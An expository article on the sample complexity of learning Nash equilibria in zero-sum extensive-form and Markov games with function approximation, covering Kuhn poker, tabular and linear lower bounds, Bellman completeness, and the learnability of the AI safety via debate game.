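# Learning equilibria of large games with function approximation

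## Information sets and the cost of learning each one separately

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. A computer can calculate an equilibrium directly if the game is small and its rules are known. If the rules are unknown or the game is too large to write out, the players have to learn an equilibrium by playing repeatedly, and the main concern is how many games they must play.

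When players cannot see everything, as in poker, that number grows with the number of distinct situations in which a player may have to act. There are few such situations in toy card games, an enormous number in full-scale poker, and far too many to learn one by one in a game whose moves are paragraphs of text. Function approximation is meant to avoid this problem. The learner fits a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters instead of learning what to do in each situation separately, so experience in one situation also changes its estimates in others.

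### A three-card example

The usual model of a game with hidden information is the extensive-form game, a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves by the players or by chance, such as a deal of cards. Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1950, is about the smallest interesting example. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. Player one checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, player two folds or calls. After a check, player two may also check, which ends the betting, or bet, in which case player one folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card takes the pot.

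Suppose player one holds the queen. The opponent has either the jack or the king, which gives two different positions in the tree. Player one cannot tell them apart and so must act the same way in both, and together they form one information set. Player one can hold any of three cards and may have to act at two points (the opening move, and the reply to a bet after checking), which makes six information sets. Player two also has six, one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet. Each information set offers two actions. If X and Y are the two players' numbers of information sets, and A and B are their numbers of actions at each one, Kuhn poker has X = Y = 6 and A = B = 2.

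Almost all the theory assumes perfect recall, which means players never forget what they have seen or done. Then only one sequence of a player's own observations and moves can lead to a given information set, so the player's information sets form their own tree.

A pure strategy fixes one action at every information set, so player one has 2⁶ = 64 of them. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Kuhn proved in 1953 that players with perfect recall lose nothing if they randomise separately at each information set instead. Six probabilities can therefore replace a distribution over 64 pure strategies, which is one reason to measure a game's size by its number of information sets.

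A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other. Kuhn poker has none in pure strategies, since a player has to bluff sometimes but not always. Player one has many equilibrium strategies, each determined by the probability of betting with the jack, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives as anything from 0 to 1/3. Player two has only one equilibrium strategy. When both players use equilibrium strategies, player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

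Learners reach equilibrium only approximately, so the theory needs a measure of distance from it. Let V(μ, ν) be player one's expected payoff when player one uses strategy μ and player two uses ν. The exploitability of the pair, or duality gap, is

max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′),

the total that the two players could gain by switching to best replies. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both players of Kuhn poker toss a coin at every decision, player one's best reply to the coin-tosser earns 1/2 a chip per hand and player two's earns 5/12, so the exploitability is 11/12 of a chip. Payoffs run from −2 to +2 chips. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same gap is about 0.23.

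How fast a learner can close the gap depends on what it observes. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a family of algorithms common in computer poker, uses the whole game tree. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, plain CFR brought the exploitability of Kuhn poker below 0.01 within 930 iterations, and a refinement, CFR+, did so within 340. But each iteration sweeps the tree and evaluates moves that nobody made. Under outcome feedback, also known as bandit feedback, the learner sees only its own information sets, its own actions and the rewards along the path of the game just played. For example, a player who folds the queen never finds out whether a call would have won. All the episode counts below assume outcome feedback.

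### From low regret to equilibrium

Neither player needs to search for an equilibrium as such. It is enough that each does well by a more modest standard. Let the players play T episodes, with strategies μᵗ and νᵗ in episode t. A player's regret is the total shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight:

Regret₁ = max over μ′ of Σ V(μ′, νᵗ) − Σ V(μᵗ, νᵗ)

Regret₂ = Σ V(μᵗ, νᵗ) − min over ν′ of Σ V(μᵗ, ν′)

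Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs that the players actually obtained. V is also linear in each player's strategy, provided that one describes a strategy by the probability that the player's own moves lead to each point of the tree. The sum of V(μ′, νᵗ) over all episodes therefore equals T times V(μ′, ν̄), where ν̄ is player two's average strategy, and the same goes for player one's average μ̄. Dividing by T gives

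(Regret₁ + Regret₂) / T = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν̄) − min over ν′ of V(μ̄, ν′).

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the two averages. If each player's regret is at most C√T, the exploitability is at most 2C/√T, so T = 4C²/ε² episodes are enough to bring it down to ε. Most of the bounds contain 1/ε² for this reason.

Two details of this argument matter once function approximation replaces the table. First, the average must weight each strategy by its probability of reaching the information set. Suppose player one always bets the queen in half the episodes, and in the other half always checks it and then calls. The average strategy always calls at the second decision, because player one reaches that decision only in the episodes that start with a check. Second, the guarantee covers the average strategies, while the current strategies may keep cycling. *Optimal last-iterate convergence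 in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) concerns convergence of the current strategy. Its extension to extensive-form games still measures the game's size by the total number of actions across all information sets of both players.

### The tabular bound and its matching lower bound

A tabular learner keeps a separate entry for every information set and shares nothing between them. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, settled how many episodes such learning takes, up to factors in the horizon H (the number of decision steps in an episode) and logarithms. Two players who learn against each other reach exploitability ε after about

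(XA + YB) / ε²

episodes. The best earlier bound was (X²A + Y²B)/ε², which is larger by a factor of about the number of information sets. In their convention T counts episodes and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. The full bound multiplies the expression above by H³ and a logarithm.

Their main algorithm, Balanced Online Mirror Descent, starts from uniformly random play and updates the player's strategy after each episode. The player records the loss, one minus the reward, at each step and divides it by the probability that its own strategy would make the moves leading there, plus a small constant. The division compensates for the episodes in which the player went elsewhere, and the constant keeps the estimate from becoming too large when the probability is tiny. Any move off the path gets an estimated loss of zero. The player then picks the strategy that minimises the estimated loss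 plus a penalty for moving far from the previous strategy, which changes its behaviour only at the information sets it has just visited.

The improvement on earlier work comes from the penalty and the small constant. A player who randomises evenly at every step visits a small branch of the tree as often as a huge one, so each information set inside the huge branch gets very few visits. Bai and colleagues correct for this with reference strategies that choose each action in proportion to the number of later information sets it leads to. In Kuhn poker, player one reaches a second decision only by checking, so the reference strategy for that second decision always checks at the first.

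The correction requires the player to know the shape of the tree in advance, though not its probabilities or rewards. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, removed that requirement with an algorithm that needs about H²(XA + YB)/ε² episodes, H times as many as their algorithm for a known tree. For a known tree with the same number of actions everywhere, their bound depends on the horizon only through logarithmic factors. In their tests on three small games with tuned learning rates, methods with very different guarantees performed about equally well. The bounds describe the worst game of a given size, and a particular game can be much easier.

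Bai and colleagues proved, though, that for any algorithm some game requires at least a constant times (XA + YB)/ε² episodes. The hard game in their proof has no hidden information, and the opponent's actions have no effect. The player makes H choices in a row, each among A actions, and every sequence of choices ends at its own leaf, which gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0. The game is like a combination lock with Aᴴ combinations, one of which may have a slightly higher chance of reward than the rest, and trying one combination gives no information about the others. Telling a probability of 1/2 from 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tries, as with a biased coin, and the player has to do this for every combination, which takes about Aᴴ/ε² episodes in total. Since the tree has at most 2Aᴴ⁻¹ information sets, XA is at most twice the number of combinations, so this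 total is at least of order XA/ε². Exchanging the players' roles gives the term YB/ε².

Bai and colleagues mention another construction that is perhaps easier to picture. Chance deals the player one of X cards, and the player answers with one of A actions. If the best answers to different cards are unrelated, the player must learn each one separately. This takes about A/ε² visits to each card, and any one card turns up in only one episode out of X.

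Both constructions assume that what happens at one information set carries no information about the others. Neither involves bluffing or concealment. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of unrelated things to learn, and it applies to any method, including neural networks, that must work on every possible game of that size.

### From card games to arguments

For Kuhn poker, XA + YB is 24, so at ε = 0.1 the formula gives 24/0.01 = 2,400 episodes, ignoring constants, the horizon and logarithms. With H = 3, the factor H³ in Bai and colleagues' bound would alone raise this to about 65,000. An exploitability of 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1 is not a very demanding target, since it is a bit less than half the exploitability of choosing every action by coin toss.

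The table below applies the same bare formula to larger games. Leduc poker has six cards, two betting rounds and, according to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), 936 information sets. The action totals for the three small games come from Fiegel and colleagues. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives exact action totals for two versions of two-player Texas hold'em: the limit version, which has fixed bet sizes, and the largest no-limit version then used at the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

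| Game | XA + YB | (XA + YB)/ε² at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 24 | 2,400 |
| Leduc poker | 2,184 | 218,400 |
| Liar's dice | 49,140 | 4.9 million |
| Limit hold'em | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| No-limit hold'em | 1.9 × 10¹⁶² | 1.9 × 10¹⁶⁴ |

At a million hands a second, the figure for limit hold'em comes to roughly 2,600 years. For no-limit hold'em no comparison helps.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides who wins, and each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, one can hope that both agents try to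 tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, and that some form of self-play can find an approximate equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debate as a two-player zero-sum extensive-form game. In their basic version, both debaters know the facts and hear every argument, and the only hidden information is the other's opening answer, because they choose their answers simultaneously. Hidden information matters more when each debater has private observations.

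Irving and colleagues hoped that training would find the equilibrium, but later theory has mostly analysed what optimal debaters would achieve. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this work largely leaves out the learning problem, even though a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it.

A table cannot find the equilibrium because it would need too many entries. Suppose each message is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a large model by debate with critiques of up to 150 words, so this length is realistic. One message can then take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. At their second turn, the debater who spoke first has seen two messages, their own and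 the reply. There are 50,000²⁰⁰ such transcripts, about 10⁹⁴⁰, and each is a separate information set. Multiplying by the number of possible next messages gives about 10¹⁴¹⁰ entries for that turn alone. Treating each token as a separate move reduces the number of actions to 50,000, but every unfinished message becomes a new information set, so the total number of entries stays about the same.

This is a worst-case count, and nearly all of those transcripts are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10²⁰⁰ transcripts would remain, which is more than the number of information sets in no-limit hold'em and still too many to learn separately.

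More importantly, real arguments are related to one another. Two transcripts may differ by a comma, or make the same objection in different words, and a good reply to one is then very likely a good reply to the other. A tabular learner still has to learn each reply from scratch. In poker, hands that differ only by a relabelling of the suits are strategically identical, and Johanson reports that merging them shrinks limit hold'em from 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 1.4 × 10¹³ at no loss. He adds that a player with a $20,000 stack probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. No rules guarantee that two arguments are alike, as the rules of poker do for suits, so a representation of language would have to capture the similarity approximately, and usually would have to learn it from data.

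### What a bound could depend on instead

Most of the theory of function approximation in games began with Markov games, a simpler model in which both players see the current state. At each of H steps, the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the two players' actions. A partially observable Markov game works the same way, except that each player sees only their own observations. Bai and colleagues write extensive-form games as partially observable Markov games in which the state is the true position and each player observes only their information set containing it.

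In a Markov game, many histories can lead to the same state, as when two orders of moves produce the same chess position, so a table of states may be far smaller than a table of histories. In debate, however, the judge may react to anything in the transcript, so the state has to include all of it, and no two histories share a state. The table of states is therefore as large as the table of histories, even when nothing is hidden.

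Function approximation replaces the table with a function class, a set of candidate functions from which the learner chooses. In the linear case, a vector φ(x, a) of d numbers describes each information set x and action a, and the learner estimates the action's value as the inner product φ(x, a)·θ. It learns only the d entries of θ, and any episode that changes θ can change the estimates at every information set. A neural network works similarly but also learns the features.

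A successful bound would grow polynomially with d, H and 1/ε and would not contain X or Y. For a finite class of N candidate functions, log N would typically replace d. The bound must also not depend on the number of actions, A, or must at least remain useful despite it. Treating a whole message as one action makes A about 10⁴⁷⁰, while treating each token as an action reduces A to a manageable 50,000 but makes H a hundred times larger.

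None of this contradicts the lower bound, because a bound in terms of a small d can hold only for games that fit the representation. Giving each information set and action its own coordinate is always possible, but then d = XA and the linear method is the same as the tabular one. The combination-lock game needs nearly that many coordinates. Each result therefore needs explicit conditions for what counts as fitting. The usual conditions are that the class contains the functions to be learned (realizability) and, often, that applying a one-step backup to a function in the class gives another function that the learner can represent (Bellman completeness).

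The tabular algorithms also do not carry over unchanged, for reasons that Fiegel and colleagues list among their open problems. Dividing losses by the probability of one's own moves gives estimates of very high variance in large games. If a debater's opening message were a uniformly random string, the algorithm would have to divide by 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and only the small constant in the denominator would keep the result finite. Averaging is also a problem, because the guarantee applies to the average strategy, and averaging the parameters of many neural networks does not in general average the strategies they encode. Hidden information adds a further difficulty. In a Markov game, the state and the players' strategies determine the value of continuing, whereas the value of an information set also depends on how likely the opponent's moves were to lead to each position in it.

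## What a representation must satisfy: realizability and Bellman completeness

In a Markov game both players see the state, so anyone who knows the rewards and the transition probabilities can solve the game backwards. At the last step, H, each state is a matrix game in which player one chooses a row, player two chooses a column, and the entry is the reward. The value of a matrix game is the highest expected reward that player one can guarantee by randomising over the rows. Once the values at step H are known, each state at step H − 1 becomes a matrix game too, with entries equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and so on back to the first step. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) describes this calculation, which requires solving a small linear program at every state.

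A learner with function approximation also works backwards, but it has only sampled games and a class of candidate functions. Its success depends on how well the class can represent the result of carrying a function back one step.

### Two Bellman operators

Let f(s′, a′, b′) be an estimate of the total reward from the next step onwards if the players choose a′ and b′ in state s′. The Nash Bellman operator T carries it back one step by assuming that both players will play the matrix game at s′ optimally:

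(T f)(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + E[ max over p, min over q, of Σ p(a′) q(b′) f(s′, a′, b′) ].

Here p and q are probability distributions over the two players' actions, and E is the expectation over the next state s′. The true equilibrium value function is usually called Q*. If f is Q* at the next step, then T f is Q* at this step.

The second operator fixes player one's policy μ and lets only the opponent optimise:

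(T^μ f)(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + E[ min over q of Σ μ(a′ | s′) q(b′) f(s′, a′, b′) ].

Backward induction with T^μ gives the value of μ against its best response. The equilibrium value minus this value is player one's share of the exploitability. *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (Zhan, Lee and Yang, 2022) uses a third version of the operator that fixes both players' policies, so the backup is an average with no optimisation.

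If player two has only one action, the minimum disappears, leaving only the maximum over a′. T is then the ordinary Bellman operator of a Markov decision process (MDP), the single-player version of the model.

A learner who does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute the average over s′. It can instead collect samples, each consisting of a state, two actions, a reward and the next state, and fit a function by least squares to the targets "reward plus estimated value of the next state". Least-squares value iteration repeats this from step H down to step 1. Realizability ensures that the class contains the function the learner is trying to find, and Bellman completeness ensures that it also contains the correct answer to each regression.

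### Realizability in a game

Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, stated both conditions for Markov games with general function classes. They scale the rewards so that the total over an episode lies between 0 and 1. The learner receives a class F, with a set of candidate functions for each step. Every candidate f implies a policy μ_f for player one, which plays the equilibrium strategy of the matrix f(s, ·, ·) in each state s. Their realizability assumption, in its exact form, has two parts:

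- F contains the equilibrium value function Q*.
- For every f in F, F also contains the value function of μ_f against its best response.

The usual single-agent assumption includes only the first part, with the optimal value function in place of Q*. The second part is needed because the learner has to evaluate its own intermediate policies. A player who knew only the equilibrium values could not tell how an imperfect policy would do against a competent opponent, which is what determines the policy's quality in a game.

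The second part makes the assumption much harder to check. In a single-agent problem, enlarging the class can only help, since a larger class is more likely to contain the one function that matters. In a game, each added function defines a new policy, and the class must also contain that policy's value against a perfect opponent, who may exploit it in complicated ways. This requirement holds even for policies that nobody would want to play.

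Jin and colleagues show that a learner can drop the second part if it controls only player one and its goal is only to earn, on average, almost as much as the equilibrium value against whatever opponent it meets. It is then enough that F contains Q* and that the learner can represent the Nash backups of functions in F. But this does not produce an equilibrium strategy. A weak opponent may never expose the flaws in player one's play, in which case no algorithm could learn to correct them from those games.

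### Bellman completeness

For Bellman completeness, the learner receives a second function class G, used only to hold backups. For any two functions f and f′ in F, G is assumed to contain T f and T^μ f′, where μ = μ_f. The Nash backup T f is the case f′ = f, because μ_f is optimal for f. If F has N functions per step, G may have to contain N² different backups, since each function can be backed up under the policy of any other. The single-agent version has only N.

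A common choice is G = F, so that the backup of any function in F is also in F. This implies realizability, because applying the operators backwards, starting from zero after the last step, gives the value functions that realizability requires, and each of them is in F.

Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, state completeness in this form and point out its main drawback: adding a function to F can break it. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) credits this observation to Chen and Jiang (2019). For example, suppose state s leads to state u, state t leads to state v, and no reward comes before u and v, which are equally good. Let the class contain only functions that give s and t the same value, and u and v the same value. Backing up such a function gives equal values to s and t, so the class is complete. Now add a function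 that assigns 1 to u and 0 to v. Its backup assigns 1 to s and 0 to t, and the class has no such function. Adding that function too may not restore completeness, because its own backup to the previous step may be missing.

A larger model, the usual remedy for a poor fit in machine learning, does not necessarily help satisfy Bellman completeness. A larger neural network can represent more backups, but it also contains more functions whose backups it must represent. Enlarging G alone does not violate the assumption, but it slows learning because the number of episodes grows with log |G|.

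A learner needs the backups of wrong functions because random transitions add noise to its test of each candidate. Suppose it tests a candidate by comparing the candidate's prediction at one step with the reward plus the candidate's value for the next state, and suppose the reward is zero. Candidate A predicts 0.5 now and either 0 or 1 at the next state, with equal probability. It is consistent on average, but its mean squared error is 0.25 because the next state is random. Candidate B predicts 0.5 now and 0.6 in every next state. It is inconsistent, but its error is only 0.01, so a learner that compares only these errors would choose B.

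The solution is to compare each candidate with the best possible fit to its own targets. For A, the best fit is 0.5 with an error of 0.25, so A has no excess error. For B, the best fit is 0.6 with an error of zero, so B has an excess error of 0.01, which can be detected with enough data. But this works only if G contains the constant 0.6, which is the backup of B. Otherwise B's own prediction may be the best fit available, in which case B also shows no excess error. Xiong and colleagues call completeness the key to handling this sampling variance and consider an analysis without it very challenging.

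### Minimax values are not linear

Linear functions do not automatically satisfy completeness. Averaging over next states is a linear operation, but the backup first takes a minimax value at each next state, which is not linear.

A matrix game pays player one a if both players choose their first action, b if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise, with a and b positive. If player one chooses the first row with probability p, the expected payoffs in the two columns are pa and (1 − p)b. Player one's best choice of p makes these equal, which gives p = b/(a + b) and a value of ab/(a + b). For (a, b) = (1, 1) the value is 1/2, and for (3, 1) it is 3/4. The average of these two games is (2, 1), and its value is 2/3 rather than 5/8, the average of the two values.

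For an example of how this breaks completeness, consider three states u, v and w with payoffs (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 1). Suppose the feature vectors at w are halfway between those at u and v, so that any linear function gives w the average of its payoffs at u and v. Suppose also that one step earlier there are three moves, one leading to each state, and that the features of the move to w are halfway between those of the other two. A linear function must then value the move to w at the average of its values for the other two moves. The backed-up values are 1/2, 3/4 and 2/3, but the average of 1/2 and 3/4 is 5/8. No linear function therefore matches all three, and the best one has a largest error of 1/48.

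Single-agent problems have the same difficulty, since a maximum is not linear either. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a maximum of 1, but their average, (1/2, 1/2), has a maximum of 1/2. Zhan and colleagues fix both players' policies, which removes the optimisation and makes the backup an average of f. But their conditions must then hold for every pair of policies the players might use, at least when the opponent adapts to what it has seen, and these policies may treat u, v and w quite differently.

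The linearity therefore has to come from the transitions. If the third move in the example instead leads to u or v with probability 1/2 each, and never to w, its features are still halfway between those of the other two moves, and its backed-up value is now 5/8, exactly as a linear function predicts. How the values of u and v were computed no longer matters. More generally, if the probability of each next state is linear in the features of the current state and actions, then so is the expected value of any function of the next state, even a nonlinear one. Games with this property and linear rewards are called linear Markov games, and they always satisfy completeness. Jin and colleagues note that completeness of a linear class is strictly more general, since it concerns only the backups of functions in the class.

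### Why realizability alone is not enough

Completeness is an awkward assumption, but realizability alone is not enough for decisions over many steps, even with a single player. It is enough in supervised learning, where a number of examples polynomial in d suffices to find a function that is linear in d known features.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that when only Q* is linear in the features, finding a good action can take a number of samples exponential in d or in H, whichever is smaller, even if the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state. In their hard examples, the best action at the last step beats the others by an exponentially small margin. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant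 Suboptimality Gap*, showed that an exponential lower bound still holds when the best action is always better by a constant, if the learner has to play from the start each time.

The construction uses m unit vectors v₁, …, vₘ in d dimensions, any two of which have an inner product between −1/6 and 1/6. Because the vectors need only be nearly perpendicular, m can be exponentially large in d, here about e^(d/288), whereas at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular. The problem has m ordinary states, m actions and one further state in which play is over. Each number from 1 to m labels both a state and an action. The player does not know which action, a*, is the right one.

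Suppose the player is in state i and chooses a different action j. Let p = vᵢ·vⱼ + 1/3, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. If j is a*, the player receives p and play ends. If not, the player pays p/3, moves to state j with probability p, and otherwise play ends. (Choosing action i in state i ends play with a reward of 1/8. This takes care of the state whose number is a*.)

Now work out what a wrong action is worth. In state j the best action is a*, which earns vⱼ·v* + 1/3, where v* is the vector of a*. Choosing j in state i is therefore worth

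−p/3 + p(vⱼ·v* + 1/3) = p vⱼ·v*.

The terms with 1/3 cancel, leaving the inner product of p vⱼ, which the player knows, with v*, which the player does not know. The same formula gives the right value, p, for a*, since v* has length 1. With one extra coordinate for the special cases, Q* is exactly linear. The best action's value exceeds that of every other action by at least 1/24.

Yet the player learns almost nothing about a* by playing, because before the last step the rewards and transitions that follow a wrong action are the same whatever a* is. The player can identify a* only by choosing it from among m actions, or by reaching step H, where the rewards do depend on v*. Since play continues with probability at most 1/2 at each step, the probability of reaching step H is exponentially small in H. Getting within 0.05 of the best possible total reward therefore takes at least 2^(c·min(d,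 H)) episodes, for some constant c > 0.

This problem is the combination lock from the tabular lower bound, with features that can represent the right combination but do not help the player find it. The linear function for the guess that the right action is k agrees with its own backup before the last step, except where the player tries k or a*. So each trial can eliminate one guess but leaves nearly all the others possible. Completeness must fail in this problem, because with it a polynomial number of episodes would be enough.

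The construction's constants are small, so the numbers become prohibitively large only when d is in the thousands. There are 32 actions at d = 1,000 and about 10¹⁵ at d = 10,000. The construction also needs exponentially many actions, and Wang and colleagues left open in 2021 whether a similar bound holds with polynomially many. A debate in which a whole message counts as one action has more than enough actions.

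Deterministic transitions don't avoid the problem either. In a debate, the current transcript and the new message determine the next transcript, and only the judge's verdict may be random. The examples of Weisz and colleagues also have deterministic transitions and a random reward at the end. But if the rewards are deterministic too, a single player can learn with at most d suboptimal episodes, according to an earlier result by Wen and Van Roy that they cite.

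### From one player to two

These results carry over to games because, as Lagoudakis and Parr note, a Markov game in which the opponent has only one action is an MDP. An algorithm that solved every game with a linear equilibrium value function would also solve every MDP with a linear Q* in the same number of episodes. So the lower bounds apply to any method that assumes only that the class contains Q*.

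The two lower bounds do not quite settle whether completeness is needed under the stronger realizability assumption of Jin, Liu and Yu. When the opponent is idle, that assumption requires the class to contain the value of every policy that a candidate function implies, which the lower bounds do not assume. This stronger condition might still make completeness unnecessary.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) ruled out that possibility for learning from a fixed dataset. Its examples have two actions and a class of two functions that contains the value function of every policy. The data also cover every state that any policy can reach, up to a constant factor of 16. Even so, any algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to S^(1/3), where S is the number of states. That is far fewer than a table would need, but it is still about 10³¹³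 for the 10⁹⁴⁰ transcripts that a debater may face at the second turn.

These examples are hard because the data cover too much. The dataset includes states that no policy reaches, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A learner that could play the game would never see them. When the data come from actual policies, Foster and colleagues obtain a somewhat weaker bound, the smallest of three quantities: roughly S^(1/3), an exponential in the coverage factor, and an exponential in the effective horizon. This matters for anyone who hopes to train on recorded games instead of new ones.

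### What completeness buys

For one player and linear functions, completeness is enough to learn from a polynomial number of episodes. The known general method keeps every linear function consistent with the data so far and acts on the one that predicts the highest value. The player then either does as well as predicted or gets data that rule the function out. But finding the function with the highest prediction is a nonconvex optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

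Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, gave the first algorithm that is also fast when the number of actions A is a constant. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, it finds a policy within ε of the best total reward in

(HdA/ε)^O(A)

episodes, and in similar running time. The standard way to make a learner explore is to add a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar directions in feature space. The usual bonus is quadratic in the features, so its backup need not be linear, and adding it destroys the property on which the regression depends. Golowich and Moitra constructed bonuses whose backups are linear. The price is A in the exponent, which is harmless with two actions and ruinous with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

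More recent work avoids that exponent when the transitions are deterministic. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, give an algorithm that relies on a subroutine for optimising over the features of all states and actions at once. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, need only a subroutine that finds the highest-scoring action in a given state. Their algorithm goes through the steps in order and collects a small set of policies whose feature vectors span all those that any policy can produce. Data from these policies are enough to estimate the value of any other. The number of episodes is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε and does not depend on A, even if the starting state and the rewards are random.

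A learner with few actions can find the best one by trying them all. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages it can't, so assuming a subroutine that finds the best action becomes a substantial assumption. Mhammedi and colleagues also object to a technical condition that limits the size of the parameter vectors, which appears in much of the earlier work, including Golowich and Moitra's. Under completeness these vectors can grow without bound even though the values they represent stay small, so the condition excludes some problems that are linear Bellman complete. For problems with random transitions and many actions, nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm or shown that none exists.

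Golowich and Moitra point out that under the weakest assumption, that only Q* is linear, no efficient algorithm exists unless NP = RP, an equality most complexity theorists believe is false.

One can instead assume that the value function of every policy is linear in the features. Adding features cannot break this condition, because the functions the class must contain are fixed in advance. *Frozen Policy Iteration* presents an efficient algorithm under this assumption for deterministic dynamics. For stochastic dynamics, the existing methods with polynomial sample bounds again need intractable optimisation or special subroutines. In a game, the corresponding assumption would be that the class can represent the value of every pair of policies, which is close to what Zhan, Lee and Yang assume.

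### When the assumptions hold only approximately

No practical set of features will satisfy either condition exactly. Jin, Liu and Yu therefore allow an error ε_real in realizability and an error ε_comp in completeness, so that each required function needs only to lie within that distance of some function in the class. Their algorithm, in which a second player learns to exploit the first, then finds a policy for player one whose guaranteed payoff falls short of the equilibrium value by at most a constant times

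ε + H√d (ε_real + ε_comp)

after about H²d log(|F||G|)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithms. Here d is the Bellman eluder dimension, a measure of complexity that for a complete linear class is at most about the number of features. More episodes reduce the first term but leave the second as it is. The same allowance deals with infinite classes, which one can replace by a finite grid of functions at the cost of a small extra error.

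With six messages and 1,000 features, the factor H√d is about 190, so the two errors together must stay below roughly 0.0005 to keep the resulting loss within 0.1, ignoring the constant. The three-state example above has a completeness error of 1/48 on payoffs of up to 3, or about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than ten times this limit. If every token counts as a step and each message has 100 tokens, H is 600 and the limit falls to about 0.000005.

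The errors are also worst-case errors over all states and actions, so a model that predicts the outcomes of typical debates very accurately may still have a large error because of one transcript that no sensible debater would produce. This standard is hard to meet for anything trained on data, since training normally controls an average error.

Part of the amplification is unavoidable. Weisz and colleagues summarise earlier results for a single player with a simulator, where linear functions of d features approximate the value of every policy to within an error ε₀. A polynomial number of queries is enough to get within about √d·ε₀ of the optimum, but getting within a constant times ε₀ can take exponentially many. Wang and colleagues report an exponential lower bound by Du and others for the case where the features approximate only Q*.

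Lagoudakis and Parr had derived a simpler guarantee for games that go on indefinitely, with a discount factor γ that shrinks the weight of each later reward. Suppose a function differs from its own Nash backup by at most δ in every state and for every pair of actions. Then the policy it implies, played against a best response, has a value within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the equilibrium value. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 200δ. It applies to any function, however the learner found it, and requires neither realizability nor completeness. But using the bound requires knowing δ, which Lagoudakis and Parr considered essentially impossible to compute when there are many states.

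## Linear and low-rank Markov games

Completeness of a function class is hard to check, but some games guarantee it. In the earlier example with the states u, v and w, linear features worked once the transition probabilities were linear in the features. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, used this property to build an algorithm that learns an equilibrium just by playing. Earlier guarantees for function approximation in games required a simulator or data that already covered the game well.

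### Why every backup is linear

In a linear Markov game, a known function φ describes each state s and pair of actions a and b by d numbers. At every step h,

r(s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b)·θ_h  and  P(s′ | s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b)·μ_h(s′).

The learner does not know the d numbers in θ_h or the d numbers in μ_h(s′) for each next state s′. In the simplest case, the entries of φ are probabilities that sum to 1. Each coordinate of μ_h is then a fixed probability distribution over next states, and there are only d of these distributions even if the game has billions of states. The players' actions affect only the probability of drawing the next state from each distribution.

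Now let V be any function of the next state. Its backup is

r(s, a, b) + E[V(s′)] = φ(s, a, b)·θ_h + Σ φ(s, a, b)·μ_h(s′) V(s′) = φ(s, a, b)·(θ_h + Σ μ_h(s′) V(s′)),

where the sums run over next states. The last bracket is a vector of d numbers that does not depend on s, a or b, so the backup is linear in φ. V can be the minimax value of a matrix game, the value against a best response or anything else. Both Bellman operators therefore turn every function into a linear one, and completeness holds.

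Tabular Markov games are a special case of linear Markov games. If each of the two players has |A| actions, we can give each combination of a state and two actions its own coordinate, so the dimension is d = |S||A|².

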